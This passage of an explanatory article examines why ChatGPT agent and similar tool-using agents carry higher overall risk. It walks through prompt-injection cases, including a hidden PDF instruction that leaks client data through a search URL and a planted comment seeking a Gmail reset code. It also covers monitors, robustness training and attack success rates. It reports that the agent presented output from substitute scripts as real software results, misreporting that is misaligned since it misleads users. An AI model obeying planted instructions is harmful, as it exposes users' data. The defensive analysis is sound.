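# Why More Tools Raise an AI Agent's Risk: Safeguards for Private Data, Network Access and Wide Release, and the Safety Case

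## ChatGPT agent and what OpenAI said about its risk

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A tool is anything the model can operate, such as a web browser, a terminal for running code, or a link to a mail account. A chatbot without tools can only return text for a person to act on, but an agent can act itself, for example by opening a user's mail account or by filling in and submitting a form.

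One such product, ChatGPT agent, reached its first users on 17 July 2025, when OpenAI published a launch post and a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards). In the launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI told customers that its new safeguards significantly reduced risk but that the overall risk was still higher.

OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. The 2025 launch is still a good starting point because OpenAI publicly described the tools, the dangers and many of the safeguards on the same day.

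### The tools

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier OpenAI products, Operator and deep research. Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser roughly as a person does. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model interpreted screenshots of the page, including its buttons, menus and text fields, and responded with a cursor and keyboard. It could not produce a detailed report. Deep research searched the web over many steps and wrote up what it found, but it could not click through a site or reach pages behind a login. OpenAI combined the two after noticing that many of the requests people gave Operator were better suited to deep research.

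The combined agent had a visual browser like Operator's, a faster text-only browser for reading, and a terminal. It could also call APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data directly, and use connectors, which let ChatGPT read data from a user's account in another service, such as Gmail or Google Drive. At launch, connectors were read-only. To send a message or change a file, the agent needed the user to take over the browser briefly and log in to the site.

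The agent's tools all ran on one virtual computer, so it could download a file, alter it with a command in the terminal and then open the result in the browser. The computer was OpenAI's rather than the user's. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in an independent catalogue of agents, describes it as a hosted environment with a sandboxed terminal. A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks the agent's commands can reach. As one of these limits, OpenAI restricted the terminal's network access at launch to downloading images, certain datasets and related information.

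A sandbox on a remote server protects the user's disk from faulty commands. It gives much less protection to a mailbox the user has connected, because the agent can bring the mail into the sandbox.

### One request, step by step

The sample requests in the launch post include a briefing on upcoming client meetings, based on the user's calendar and recent news. A user might ask for this briefing as slides. OpenAI did not publish a log of such a task, but the likely steps can be inferred fairly closely from the agent's tools.

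The agent first reads the user's calendar through a connector or an API. The clients' names, the meeting times and any notes the user wrote, which might include the price of a deal, enter the model's context, which is the text it processes at each step. So far the agent has taken in private data, but it has not sent anything to a stranger or read anything a stranger wrote.

The news search changes that. The agent looks up each client by name, mostly in the text browser, and switches to the visual browser when it needs to click on something. Each search sends a client's name out. A website operator learns little from one visit, but a series of searches can reveal a client list, which may be confidential. Every page the agent reads also adds text written by strangers to the same context as the calendar notes.

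Here an attacker can attempt prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads, in the hope that they override the user's request. The attacker can plant them on a web page the agent is likely to visit, without access to the user's account or OpenAI's computers. OpenAI pointed out that the instructions can be hidden in the page's invisible elements or metadata, where a human visitor would not see them.

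To make the slides, the agent writes and runs code in the terminal. It may want a photograph or a chart to go with the text, and so it may send a network request from a machine that now holds the client notes. Then it hands over the deck. (OpenAI described the slide feature as a beta and warned that the output could look rudimentary.)

If the user stops there, the task has changed nothing in the outside world. But if the user adds "and email it to the team", the mail connector isn't enough, because it can read mail but not send it. The user therefore logs in to the mail site in the agent's browser and hands control back. The agent can then send messages under the user's name, though OpenAI trained it to ask before doing so.

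During this ordinary office task, one program had access to private notes, text from strangers and several ways to send data out. Data exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it, requires little more than that.

### What "overall risk profile" means

OpenAI made this point in general terms in the launch post. After listing its new safeguards, it wrote that the agent's "expanded tools and broader user reach mean its overall risk profile is higher."

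The sentence does not specify what the risk is higher than. The surrounding passage mentions Operator's research preview, whose controls OpenAI had strengthened, and notes that users could now ask ChatGPT itself to take actions on the web for the first time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is more explicit, stating that prompt injections could do more damage than in previous launches because this agent had access to more tools at the same time. The sentence therefore most likely means that the risk is higher than with OpenAI's earlier products, especially Operator.

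"Expanded tools" refers to two changes in the example above. The agent could work directly with the user's data, through connectors or sites the user had logged it into, and it had a terminal with limited network access. OpenAI gave both as reasons for adding safeguards.

"Broader user reach" refers to who had access to the product. OpenAI had released Operator to a limited group so that it could watch real use closely before expanding access. ChatGPT agent went to Pro subscribers on the first day and to Plus and Team subscribers within days, and business and education customers were due to get it in the following weeks. It was not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

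OpenAI has since expanded both the agent's tools and its availability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced the successor, ChatGPT Work, in July 2026. In the desktop app, it can use local files and click and type in programs on the user's computer. It can also run scheduled tasks while the user is away. OpenAI made the desktop app available on every plan, including the free one, whereas ChatGPT agent had been limited to paying customers.

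OpenAI also said that safeguards had reduced risk significantly. The two claims are consistent if inherent risk, the risk before safeguards, is separated from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. Safeguards can remove a large share of the inherent risk and still leave more residual risk than the last product had, if the inherent risk has grown by more than the safeguards remove.

OpenAI's tests of Operator give a rough measure of the agent's inherent risk. The company ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and managing email. OpenAI counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five, which included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date, were harder to undo or possibly severe. OpenAI estimated that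 its safeguards reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. The main safeguard was confirmations, in which the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it.

If that reduction applied evenly to the number of errors, between one and two per hundred tasks would remain. If people then ran ten times as many tasks, the total number of errors would return to about what it was before OpenAI added any safeguard, even though the safeguard worked as well as before. This calculation is only an illustration, since 100 prompts is a small sample and OpenAI's estimate may describe the severity of errors as much as their number. It also leaves out attackers, who do not cause errors at random.

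OpenAI did not define "overall risk profile". Its Operator system card had described layers of safeguards that successively reduce "the risk profile", which suggests that the term already takes safeguards into account. On that reading, it means the residual risk of the whole product across all its users. OpenAI had little to gain from telling customers that a new product carried more risk, so its claim that the risk increased is credible. But it gave no figure, so a reader of the launch post cannot tell whether the increase was slight or large.

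### Where the Preparedness Framework comes in

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models and setting the safeguards required at each level of capability. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and advises whether the safeguards are good enough to deploy a model. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

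The published documents do not show that this group weighed the "overall risk profile" and accepted it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses the words "residual risk" in describing the group's job, but the framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An emptied mailbox or a mistaken purchase falls far below that threshold, however often it happens to individual users.

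The finding that OpenAI attributed to the group on ChatGPT agent concerned biological and chemical risk. As a precaution, OpenAI had decided to treat the model as having High capability in this area, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. The system card covers the everyday dangers of an agent with a browser and access to someone's email in a separate chapter on product-specific risks. The two kinds of risk need to be judged separately, because a favourable finding on one doesn't settle the other.

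In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model neared the critical threshold for cyber capability. The breach was an intrusion by OpenAI's own agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from research to public release, some of which may still go to the Safety Advisory Group.

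### The three product risks

OpenAI had sorted Operator's risks by whether the website, the model or the user might be working against the others. It kept the same division for ChatGPT agent, where the corresponding risks were planted instructions, the agent's own mistakes and harmful requests by the user.

The help page gives an example of planted instructions. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check the calendar and recent emails. While looking at restaurants, the agent comes across a comment from an attacker instructing it to retrieve a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send the code to a website the attacker controls. Anyone who has such a code can often set a new password and take over the account.

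Each step of that attack uses access the user had granted for a good reason, since the agent needs the emails to plan the dinner and the web to find restaurants. Without the mail connection, the agent would have no emails to fetch, which is why OpenAI advised users to enable only the apps that a task needs. A planted instruction might also make the agent take some other action the user never intended, or merely give a wrong answer. In the client briefing, that could be a false report about a company's finances, which the user would then take into the meeting.

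OpenAI responded to this risk with layers of safeguards, from training to monitors. A monitor is a separate classifier or model that checks an agent's inputs, reasoning or actions for trouble. OpenAI wrote on the help page that these layers "don't eliminate all risks".

The agent can make harmful mistakes even when no one is attacking it. It might buy the wrong product, or type personal information into an online form when the user did not expect to share it. In Live Science's *OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can control your PC to do tasks*, Kofi Nyarko, a professor at Morgan State University, said that errors can come from hallucinations (false statements that a model produces as if they were true), fragile user interfaces or a misreading of the request. He considered permission prompts and the ability to interrupt the agent essential, but not enough to remove the risk entirely.

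An agent filling in a form might leak a user's address by accident, or because an attacker planted an instruction to steal it. The result may be the same for the user, but the developer can predict accidental leaks more reliably. The rate measured on typical tasks is a fair guide to future leaks as long as the tasks stay similar. An attacker who finds one route closed will look for another, so a good score against last month's attacks is weaker evidence of how the agent will handle next month's.

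Harmful requests come from the user, and the victim is often someone else. OpenAI wrote new policies or refined old ones to address them in ChatGPT agent. The agent should not go online to find or infer personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. It also should not gamble, trade in regulated goods, or transfer money between financial accounts. Some of these requests could be innocent, such as moving savings from one account to another, but OpenAI chose to have the agent refuse all account transfers because a wrong one could cost so much.

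OpenAI's summary of safeguards lists user confirmations as a protection against planted instructions and mistakes, but not against harmful requests. A user who has asked the agent to find a stranger's private details will approve the next step when the agent asks. Protection against such requests has to come from the model's refusal, limits on the sites it can visit, or OpenAI's review of how people use the product.

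## Why more tools and more users raise the overall risk

A prompt injection does harm only if several things go wrong in the same session. The agent has to come across the planted instructions, the model has to follow them, and the remaining safeguards have to miss the result. Multiplying these together gives an estimate of how many attacks will succeed:

> expected successful attacks = sessions × share of sessions that meet an attack × chance that the model yields × chance that the other layers miss it

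A session is one task that a user gives the agent. The other layers are the safeguards outside the model, such as monitors, confirmations and limits on network access. The expected harm is the number of successes times the average loss from each.

The figures in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real product.

| | Earlier product | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 million | 10 million |
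| Share that meet an attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the model yields | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Chance that the other layers miss it | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Expected successful attacks | 10 | 37.5 |

The new product has a better model and better safeguards. Attacks on it succeed less than 4% of the time, compared with 10% before. But people use it ten times as much, so the number of successful attacks nearly quadruples. To keep that number from rising, the developer would have had to cut the success rate to 1%.

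Connectors also raise the loss from each successful attack, because the attacker may now reach a whole mailbox or a drive full of files. If the average loss tripled, total harm would be about 11 times as high as before.

A product can become riskier as a whole while the typical task becomes safer for an individual user. In the same table, successful attacks fall from 10 per million sessions to 3.75, so any one session is less likely to end in a theft. The expected harm per session also falls, unless the average loss has grown to more than about 2.7 times its earlier size.

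Some of the assumptions favour the developer. The table keeps the share of sessions that meet an attack constant, but a planted web page can reach every agent that visits it, so attackers have more reason to plant one as agents become popular. If the share doubled, there would be 75 successful attacks. The developer also has to measure the last factor, the monitor's miss rate, on attacks that have already fooled the model. A monitor that is itself a language model may fall for the same trick, so its miss rate on those attacks could be much higher than its average. Newer models don't always resist attacks better, either. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent did worse against some data-theft attacks than the latest version of Operator.

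### Why tools combine rather than add

A month before ChatGPT agent came out, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described three features that he considered especially dangerous in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three.

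Each ability carries a tolerable risk on its own. An agent that reads only the user's own files does not encounter hostile instructions, and one that reads only public web pages has no private data to leak. Even two abilities together are usually not enough for an attacker to steal data. If an agent can read both private mail and hostile web pages but cannot send anything out, a planted instruction may corrupt its answer, but the attacker never receives the mail.

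The danger arises because a language model receives the user's request, the calendar notes and the web page as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably identify whose instructions it should follow. A page that contains a request for the user's data may therefore have the same effect as a request from the user.

The possible routes for stealing data multiply as the developer adds tools. Suppose an agent has two sources of private data, two sources of untrusted text and one way to send data out. An attacker then has 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 possible routes. Adding one more of each raises that to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, so going from five tools to eight more than quadruples the routes. The count is only a rough guide, because some routes will be much harder to use than others. The multiplication also helps the defender, since removing every way to send data out reduces the number of routes to zero.

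One tool can also supply more than one of the three abilities. A mail connector gives an agent access to private messages and also exposes it to untrusted text, since anyone can email the user. Willison's example of a tool with all three abilities was a connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An agent could use it to read bug reports filed by any stranger, open private code, and publish proposed changes where the stranger could see them. So the number of tools matters less than what they can reach. In its security guidance, OpenAI likewise advises businesses to consider where an agent is hosted and what it can access.

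Willison listed 17 products in which he had seen this kind of attack, including ChatGPT in April 2023 and Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the route the data used to leave. This fix works less well when users connect tools from several vendors, because no vendor controls the combination.

In a later case from Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a running collection on his weblog, the user only had to ask for a summary of a PDF. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram reported this attack on the agent in Notion, a program for shared notes and documents. The attacker hid instructions in the PDF as white text on a white background. The instructions directed the agent to find the team's client list, join the names and revenue figures into one string, and add the string to a web address. The agent then passed the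 address to its search tool, which accepted addresses as well as search terms, and the attacker's server recorded the request.

People disagree about whether developers should remove one of the three abilities or make attacks unlikely enough to tolerate. *The Economist* argued in September 2025 that AI developers should copy Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they could not trust their iron. Willison objected that a defence that stops 99% of attacks still fails as security, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 variations would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can also buy a subscription and test instructions in private before planting them on a page.

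Willison has the better argument for data whose loss would do serious harm. Extra layers still help elsewhere, since fewer attacks succeed and each success takes the attacker more effort. They also help against the agent's own mistakes.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The three conditions cover only data theft. A planted instruction could also make an agent delete files or order goods without sending the attacker any data. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged this gap and welcomed a rule from Meta that partly fills it.

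Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers any lasting effect, such as deleting a file or placing an order. If a task needs all three properties, Meta's rule requires supervision by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

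Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent the theft in any of three ways. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, the instructions never reach the model. If it has no access to the real inbox, it has no private mail to forward. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person must check each draft, the private mail does not reach the attacker. The first option would make it a poor assistant for anyone who gets mail from strangers, so developers have a strong incentive to choose the last.

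An agent's configuration may also change during a task. The agent could first research on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate with the outside before it opens internal systems. The order matters because any hostile text from the research stage stays in the model's context.

The name comes from a rule for programmers on Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, noted that the rule dates from 2019 and lets code combine any two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, but not all three.

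Meta's first diagram overstated the safety of agents with only two of the three properties. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which reproduced the diagram, describes it as labeling every overlap of two circles "Safe" and only the middle "Danger". But an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without any private data. Meta later changed the "Safe" label to "lower risk". Its definition of B also partly answers this objection because it covers sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent without B can still act, but only where it cannot break anything important.

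It can also be hard to tell which inputs are trustworthy. A company might trust its own customer database, but if a form on its public website writes to the database, strangers can write to it too. In 2025, security researchers attacked Salesforce's agent by submitting instructions through a form meant for potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent followed the instructions.

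The most practical objection to the rule is that many useful agents need all three properties, so following it often means asking a person for approval. Meta concedes that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that approval works poorly for background tasks. It also says the rule does not protect against the agent's mistakes or false information in its answers. Willison nevertheless considered the rule the best practical advice available, because existing defences had held up so poorly against persistent attackers.

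ChatGPT agent had all three properties whenever a user connected a mailbox and asked it to browse. OpenAI supplied some of the supervision that Meta's rule calls for by training the agent to ask before making purchases or sending emails. Opening a web page can also send out stolen data, because the web address can carry it. But opening a page is a much smaller step than sending an email, and an agent that asked before every page would be nearly useless for research.

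### What tools give a malicious user

The formula above covers attacks on the user. Tools can also make the agent more useful to a user who wants to harm other people. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested this for OpenAI, which reported the results in the ChatGPT agent system card. Eight SecureBio staff used a "helpful-only" research version of the agent, built to comply with requests that the public product would refuse, so their results describe the inherent risk, before OpenAI's safeguards.

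The main comparison used World-Class Biology, a test that experienced biologists wrote to measure expertise few scientists have. SecureBio treats it as a harmless stand-in for dangerous work. SecureBio chose ten questions that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. These questions depend mainly on a thorough search of the literature, for example because the answer appears in only one publication. The agent answered four of the ten correctly, whereas o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

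The test has only ten questions, and choosing them based on o3's failures makes it easier for another model to look better. Still, the difference is probably not just luck. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get four or more right only about one time in twenty.

The agent did not improve on questions that searching could not help with. On SecureBio's virology test, it failed the 15 hard questions that o3 also tends to fail. It scored below o3 on two other tests, but the product seemed to have changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent had stopped running long chains of searches and code and had begun answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. This change makes the two scores hard to interpret, though they are consistent with the view that the agent's advantage came from using its tools.

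SecureBio also had two virologists spend about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found that tasks could be "stacked" more effectively than with earlier models, so the agent could supply background knowledge, design an experiment, find protocols and give practical advice in a single interaction. With a chatbot that answers one question at a time, a user has to know what to ask next and how the answers fit together. A malicious user needs less expertise when an agent does more of that work.

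The agent still had limits even with these tools. In one task it could not install biological design software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real software's. Seven outside experts invited by OpenAI found that the agent still gave wrong details, which could set a moderately experienced person back by months. In cybersecurity, where OpenAI concentrated on tests without web browsing, the agent performed about as well as o3.

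An average is less informative for biological attacks than for small thefts, which can add up to a large loss over thousands of cases, because a single successful attack could be a catastrophe. The more important measure is the chance that at least one user is malicious, gets past the safeguards and has the skill to carry out the rest of the plan. A wider release raises that chance even if almost every new user is harmless.

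### The evidence for "higher"

OpenAI calls the risk "higher" without publishing a figure, so the claim is a judgement, and an outsider can fill in very little of the formula. The launch post and the system card do not give the number of sessions, the share of sessions that met an attack or the average loss from a successful attack. OpenAI's published injection scores cover only the model's behaviour, so they give some idea of how often an attack succeeds against the model, but not of how often the other layers miss one.

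OpenAI has better data, including an exact count of sessions. But it can count only the attacks that someone notices, and successful attacks may be the hardest to notice.

Some evidence points the other way. The AI Agent Index's entry on ChatGPT agent reports that a search for known incidents found none. This suggests that the product did not cause many visible disasters in its first months, but it is only weak reassurance, since a user whose data leaves in an ordinary-looking web request may never find out.

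### How later products word the warning

OpenAI still had this concern about its later products but did not always explain it again. When it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the announcement mostly referred readers to the ChatGPT agent system card for information about prompt injection, as Willison complained in a post collected under *560 posts tagged "security"*.

In February 2026 OpenAI made its warnings more uniform. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a short list of features in ChatGPT, Atlas and the coding agent Codex would be labeled "Elevated Risk". One is the setting that gives Codex network access. The settings screen also explains what the access changes, what risks it may introduce and when it is appropriate.

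OpenAI's stated reason is that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. It plans to remove a label once it decides that better security has reduced the risk enough for general use. The company has not published a numerical threshold for that decision, so the label, like the earlier statement about ChatGPT agent, depends on its judgement.

A label on one feature is also not well suited to warning about a combination of features. Network access is much riskier for an agent that can read a mailbox than for one working on a public coding project. OpenAI partly addresses this by advising users to take particular care with private data, but users still have to work out which connections make the feature dangerous.

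OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, used similar language in June 2026 to recommend Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. He recommended it for people with "an elevated risk profile" because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. He attributed the risk to the user, whereas the 2025 launch post attributed it to the product. Both can be right, since a thief gains more from an executive's mailbox than from most others.

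Google's notice for Antigravity, its coding agent, was more technical. By November 2025, a Google page for security researchers listed data theft and unauthorised code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" that the company was working to fix, and explained why it would not pay rewards for new reports of them. Google was frank about these issues, but ordinary customers were unlikely to see the page.

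Anthropic was much more confident in August 2026, when it announced that "auto mode" would become the default on most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, an automated check replaces most requests for approval. Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempted injections had succeeded in an evaluation it commissioned, and an employee, Thariq Shihipar, joked that the post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any such check could catch a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of the job.

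OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with what came before it, while Anthropic's staff compared auto mode with a human reviewer who approves actions one by one. An agent could be safer than a tired reviewer and still carry more total risk than earlier products.

### What developers disclose about their agents

Most developers publish less about their agents than OpenAI did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public about them by the end of 2025. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026).

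The researchers judged that 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, meaning they could do the most without human involvement. According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of these 13: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish safety reports. But a report on a model cannot cover the tools another company adds later. If that company publishes nothing, outsiders have no test results for the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication that its customers use.

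The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports only 198 gaps across all 1,350 entries. If both figures count gaps in the same way, 56% of the safety entries were empty, compared with about 6% of the rest. Staufer, one of the researchers, called the contrast between detailed product claims and thin safety evidence "a weaker form of safety washing".

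In the first edition of the catalogue, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found ample information on what agents could do but limited information on safety.

The Index records whether developers publish safety evidence more than how good that evidence is, so an agent with more disclosure isn't necessarily safer. A buyer comparing ChatGPT agent with one of the nine highly autonomous agents that lack a published evaluation would find a warning and some imperfect test scores for OpenAI's product. The other product might look safer only because its developer had published nothing that would worry the buyer.

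## Training and monitoring against planted instructions

Much ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. For example, when a carefully programmed shop website looks up a customer, it sends the database the command and the customer's name separately. If someone types a command into the name field, the database treats it as a name and does not run it.

A language model has no built-in separation between the user's request and a web page it reads, because both reach it as one sequence of text. Developers insert markers to show where the user's message ends and a web page begins, but these markers are part of the same sequence. The model learns in training to give the web page less authority than the user, and usually does so, but nothing in the program forces it to.

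An agent needs to follow some of the instructions it reads in pages and emails, so developers can't stop planted instructions by training the model to ignore all of them. A user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation guide, and a user who asks it to deal with their email wants it to do some of what colleagues have requested. A planted instruction can look exactly like these. The only difference is that the user would not want the agent to follow it, and the model has to work that out from a context the attacker has partly written.

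Putting a warning in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, doesn't create a boundary, because the warning is more text in the same sequence as any planted instructions. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, wrote in guidance that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden," as reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026).

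### How robustness training works

Robustness training makes the model better at telling which instructions to follow. OpenAI gave few details of how it trained ChatGPT agent to resist prompt injection, but the usual method is fairly simple.

The developer gives the model a task, such as comparing hotels, and plants an instruction in one of the pages it will read. An automated grader then rewards the model if it completed the task and ignored the planted instruction. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The developer repeats this with many tasks and many kinds of planted text.

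The reward has to depend on completing the task as well as resisting the attack. Otherwise the model could earn it by refusing to open web pages, or by ignoring the installation guide along with the attacker's text.

The method depends heavily on the supply of attacks, because a model that resists familiar attacks may still follow an unfamiliar one. OpenAI therefore uses a model called GPT-Red to search for new attacks automatically. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. Once the defending model resists one type of attack, the attacker gains nothing by repeating it and has to find another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company used this approach to train Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026.

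### How well ChatGPT agent resisted

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on four sets of attacks and compared it with Operator on three of them. Operator ran first on the model GPT-4o and later on o3. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each agent resisted.

| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator on o3 | Operator on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | not reported | not reported |
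| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the context, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The 99.5% figure is the weakest evidence about how well the agent would resist a determined attacker, because OpenAI generated those examples synthetically. It based the visual-browser tests on scenarios from red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. These scenarios are probably harder, since testers tend to record the attacks that work.

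The 67% is the most worrying result. The model failed in one out of three attacks that required it to fetch the data, such as the password reset code in the help page's example. This is surprising, because these attacks take more steps than those where the data is already in the model's context, which gives it more chances to notice something wrong. OpenAI did not explain the result, but the planted request may not stand out because agents fetch emails and files so routinely.

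ChatGPT agent was less robust than Operator on o3 against both kinds of data theft, by two percentage points on one and eight on the other. OpenAI did not report how many scenarios it used, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these gaps. An eight-point gap could easily be chance with 100 scenarios per agent, but is unlikely to be with 400. Either way, ChatGPT agent showed no improvement over the latest Operator on data theft, while OpenAI was giving it access to more data that could be stolen.

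These scores measure the model alone, without the monitors, confirmations and network limits around it. They also don't measure how often users lose data, because every test case contains an attack and most web pages don't.

Several cybersecurity firms joined OpenAI's own testers in attacking the agent. OpenAI used their findings to improve its safeguards but withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking how closely the test attacks resembled those used in the model's training.

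### What monitors and filters add

If the model fails to resist an attack, a monitor may still stop it. OpenAI mentions "multiple automated monitors and filters" against prompt injection in its system card, but doesn't say what each one checks or how many attacks they catch.

A monitor can read a web page before the model does and remove a suspicious passage or block the whole page. This stops the attack early, but the monitor has to predict from the text alone what the model would do with it. A monitor can instead check the agent's next action against the user's request. An agent searching for restaurants, for example, has no reason to open a password reset email. But by then the hostile text is already in the model's context, where it may affect later steps even if the monitor blocks this one. Developers can also filter what leaves the system. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend filters that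 detect and remove personal information.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a check called Auto-review. According to OpenAI, a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. It blocks any it classifies as unsafe and instructs the agent not to try anything similar. The same kind of check can catch an agent that oversteps its task even when no attacker is involved.

False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that one session in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless sessions. In 10 million sessions, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the monitor would stop about 100,000 harmless sessions. Even if it caught every attack, about 99% of its alarms would be false. A developer may therefore have the monitor let the user decide doubtful cases instead of stopping the task, but the user may not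 be able to tell which are attacks either.

OpenAI noted that it could update its monitors rapidly when it learned of new attacks. Updating a monitor is easier than updating the model because a monitor has a much narrower job. Retraining the model can change how it writes, codes or refuses requests, so the developer has to test all of these again. If a new version of a monitor works badly, the developer can usually go back to the old one without changing the model.

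Anthropic's figures show how much such an update can achieve. The company tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
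| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards was harder to attack than the newer Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The figures also give a rough value for the last factor in the earlier formula, the chance that the other layers miss an attack that fools the model. For Opus 4.5, the old safeguards missed about 95% of such attacks and the improved ones missed about 18%. A product could therefore have had safeguards that added almost no protection, and a customer would not have learned this from a list of its features.

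### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who fails once can change the wording and try again, so the most useful tests of prompt injection measure how often attacks succeed within several attempts as well as on the first.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in attacking AI models. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The article still ranked Opus 4.5 ahead of rivals such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, against which attack success rates reached 92%.

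The measured success rates rise more slowly than they would if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance. In that case, ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time and 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. The difference is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so the attacker gets through quickly in the easy ones and makes little progress in the rest. Still, an attacker who succeeds in 63% of cases has little reason to give up.

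The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts, so a buyer who sees only a model's coding results may misjudge how it behaves in a browser. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, as a person does with a mouse and keyboard, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

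Much of the earlier research tested defences against a fixed list of attacks. This is a weaker test than using an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and designs attacks to get around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, and human testers got past all of them, according to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*.

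A fixed list of attacks can still show that a new model is worse than the old one, so SC Media goes a little too far in concluding that only adaptive attacks matter in judging a defence.

### Scores in 2026

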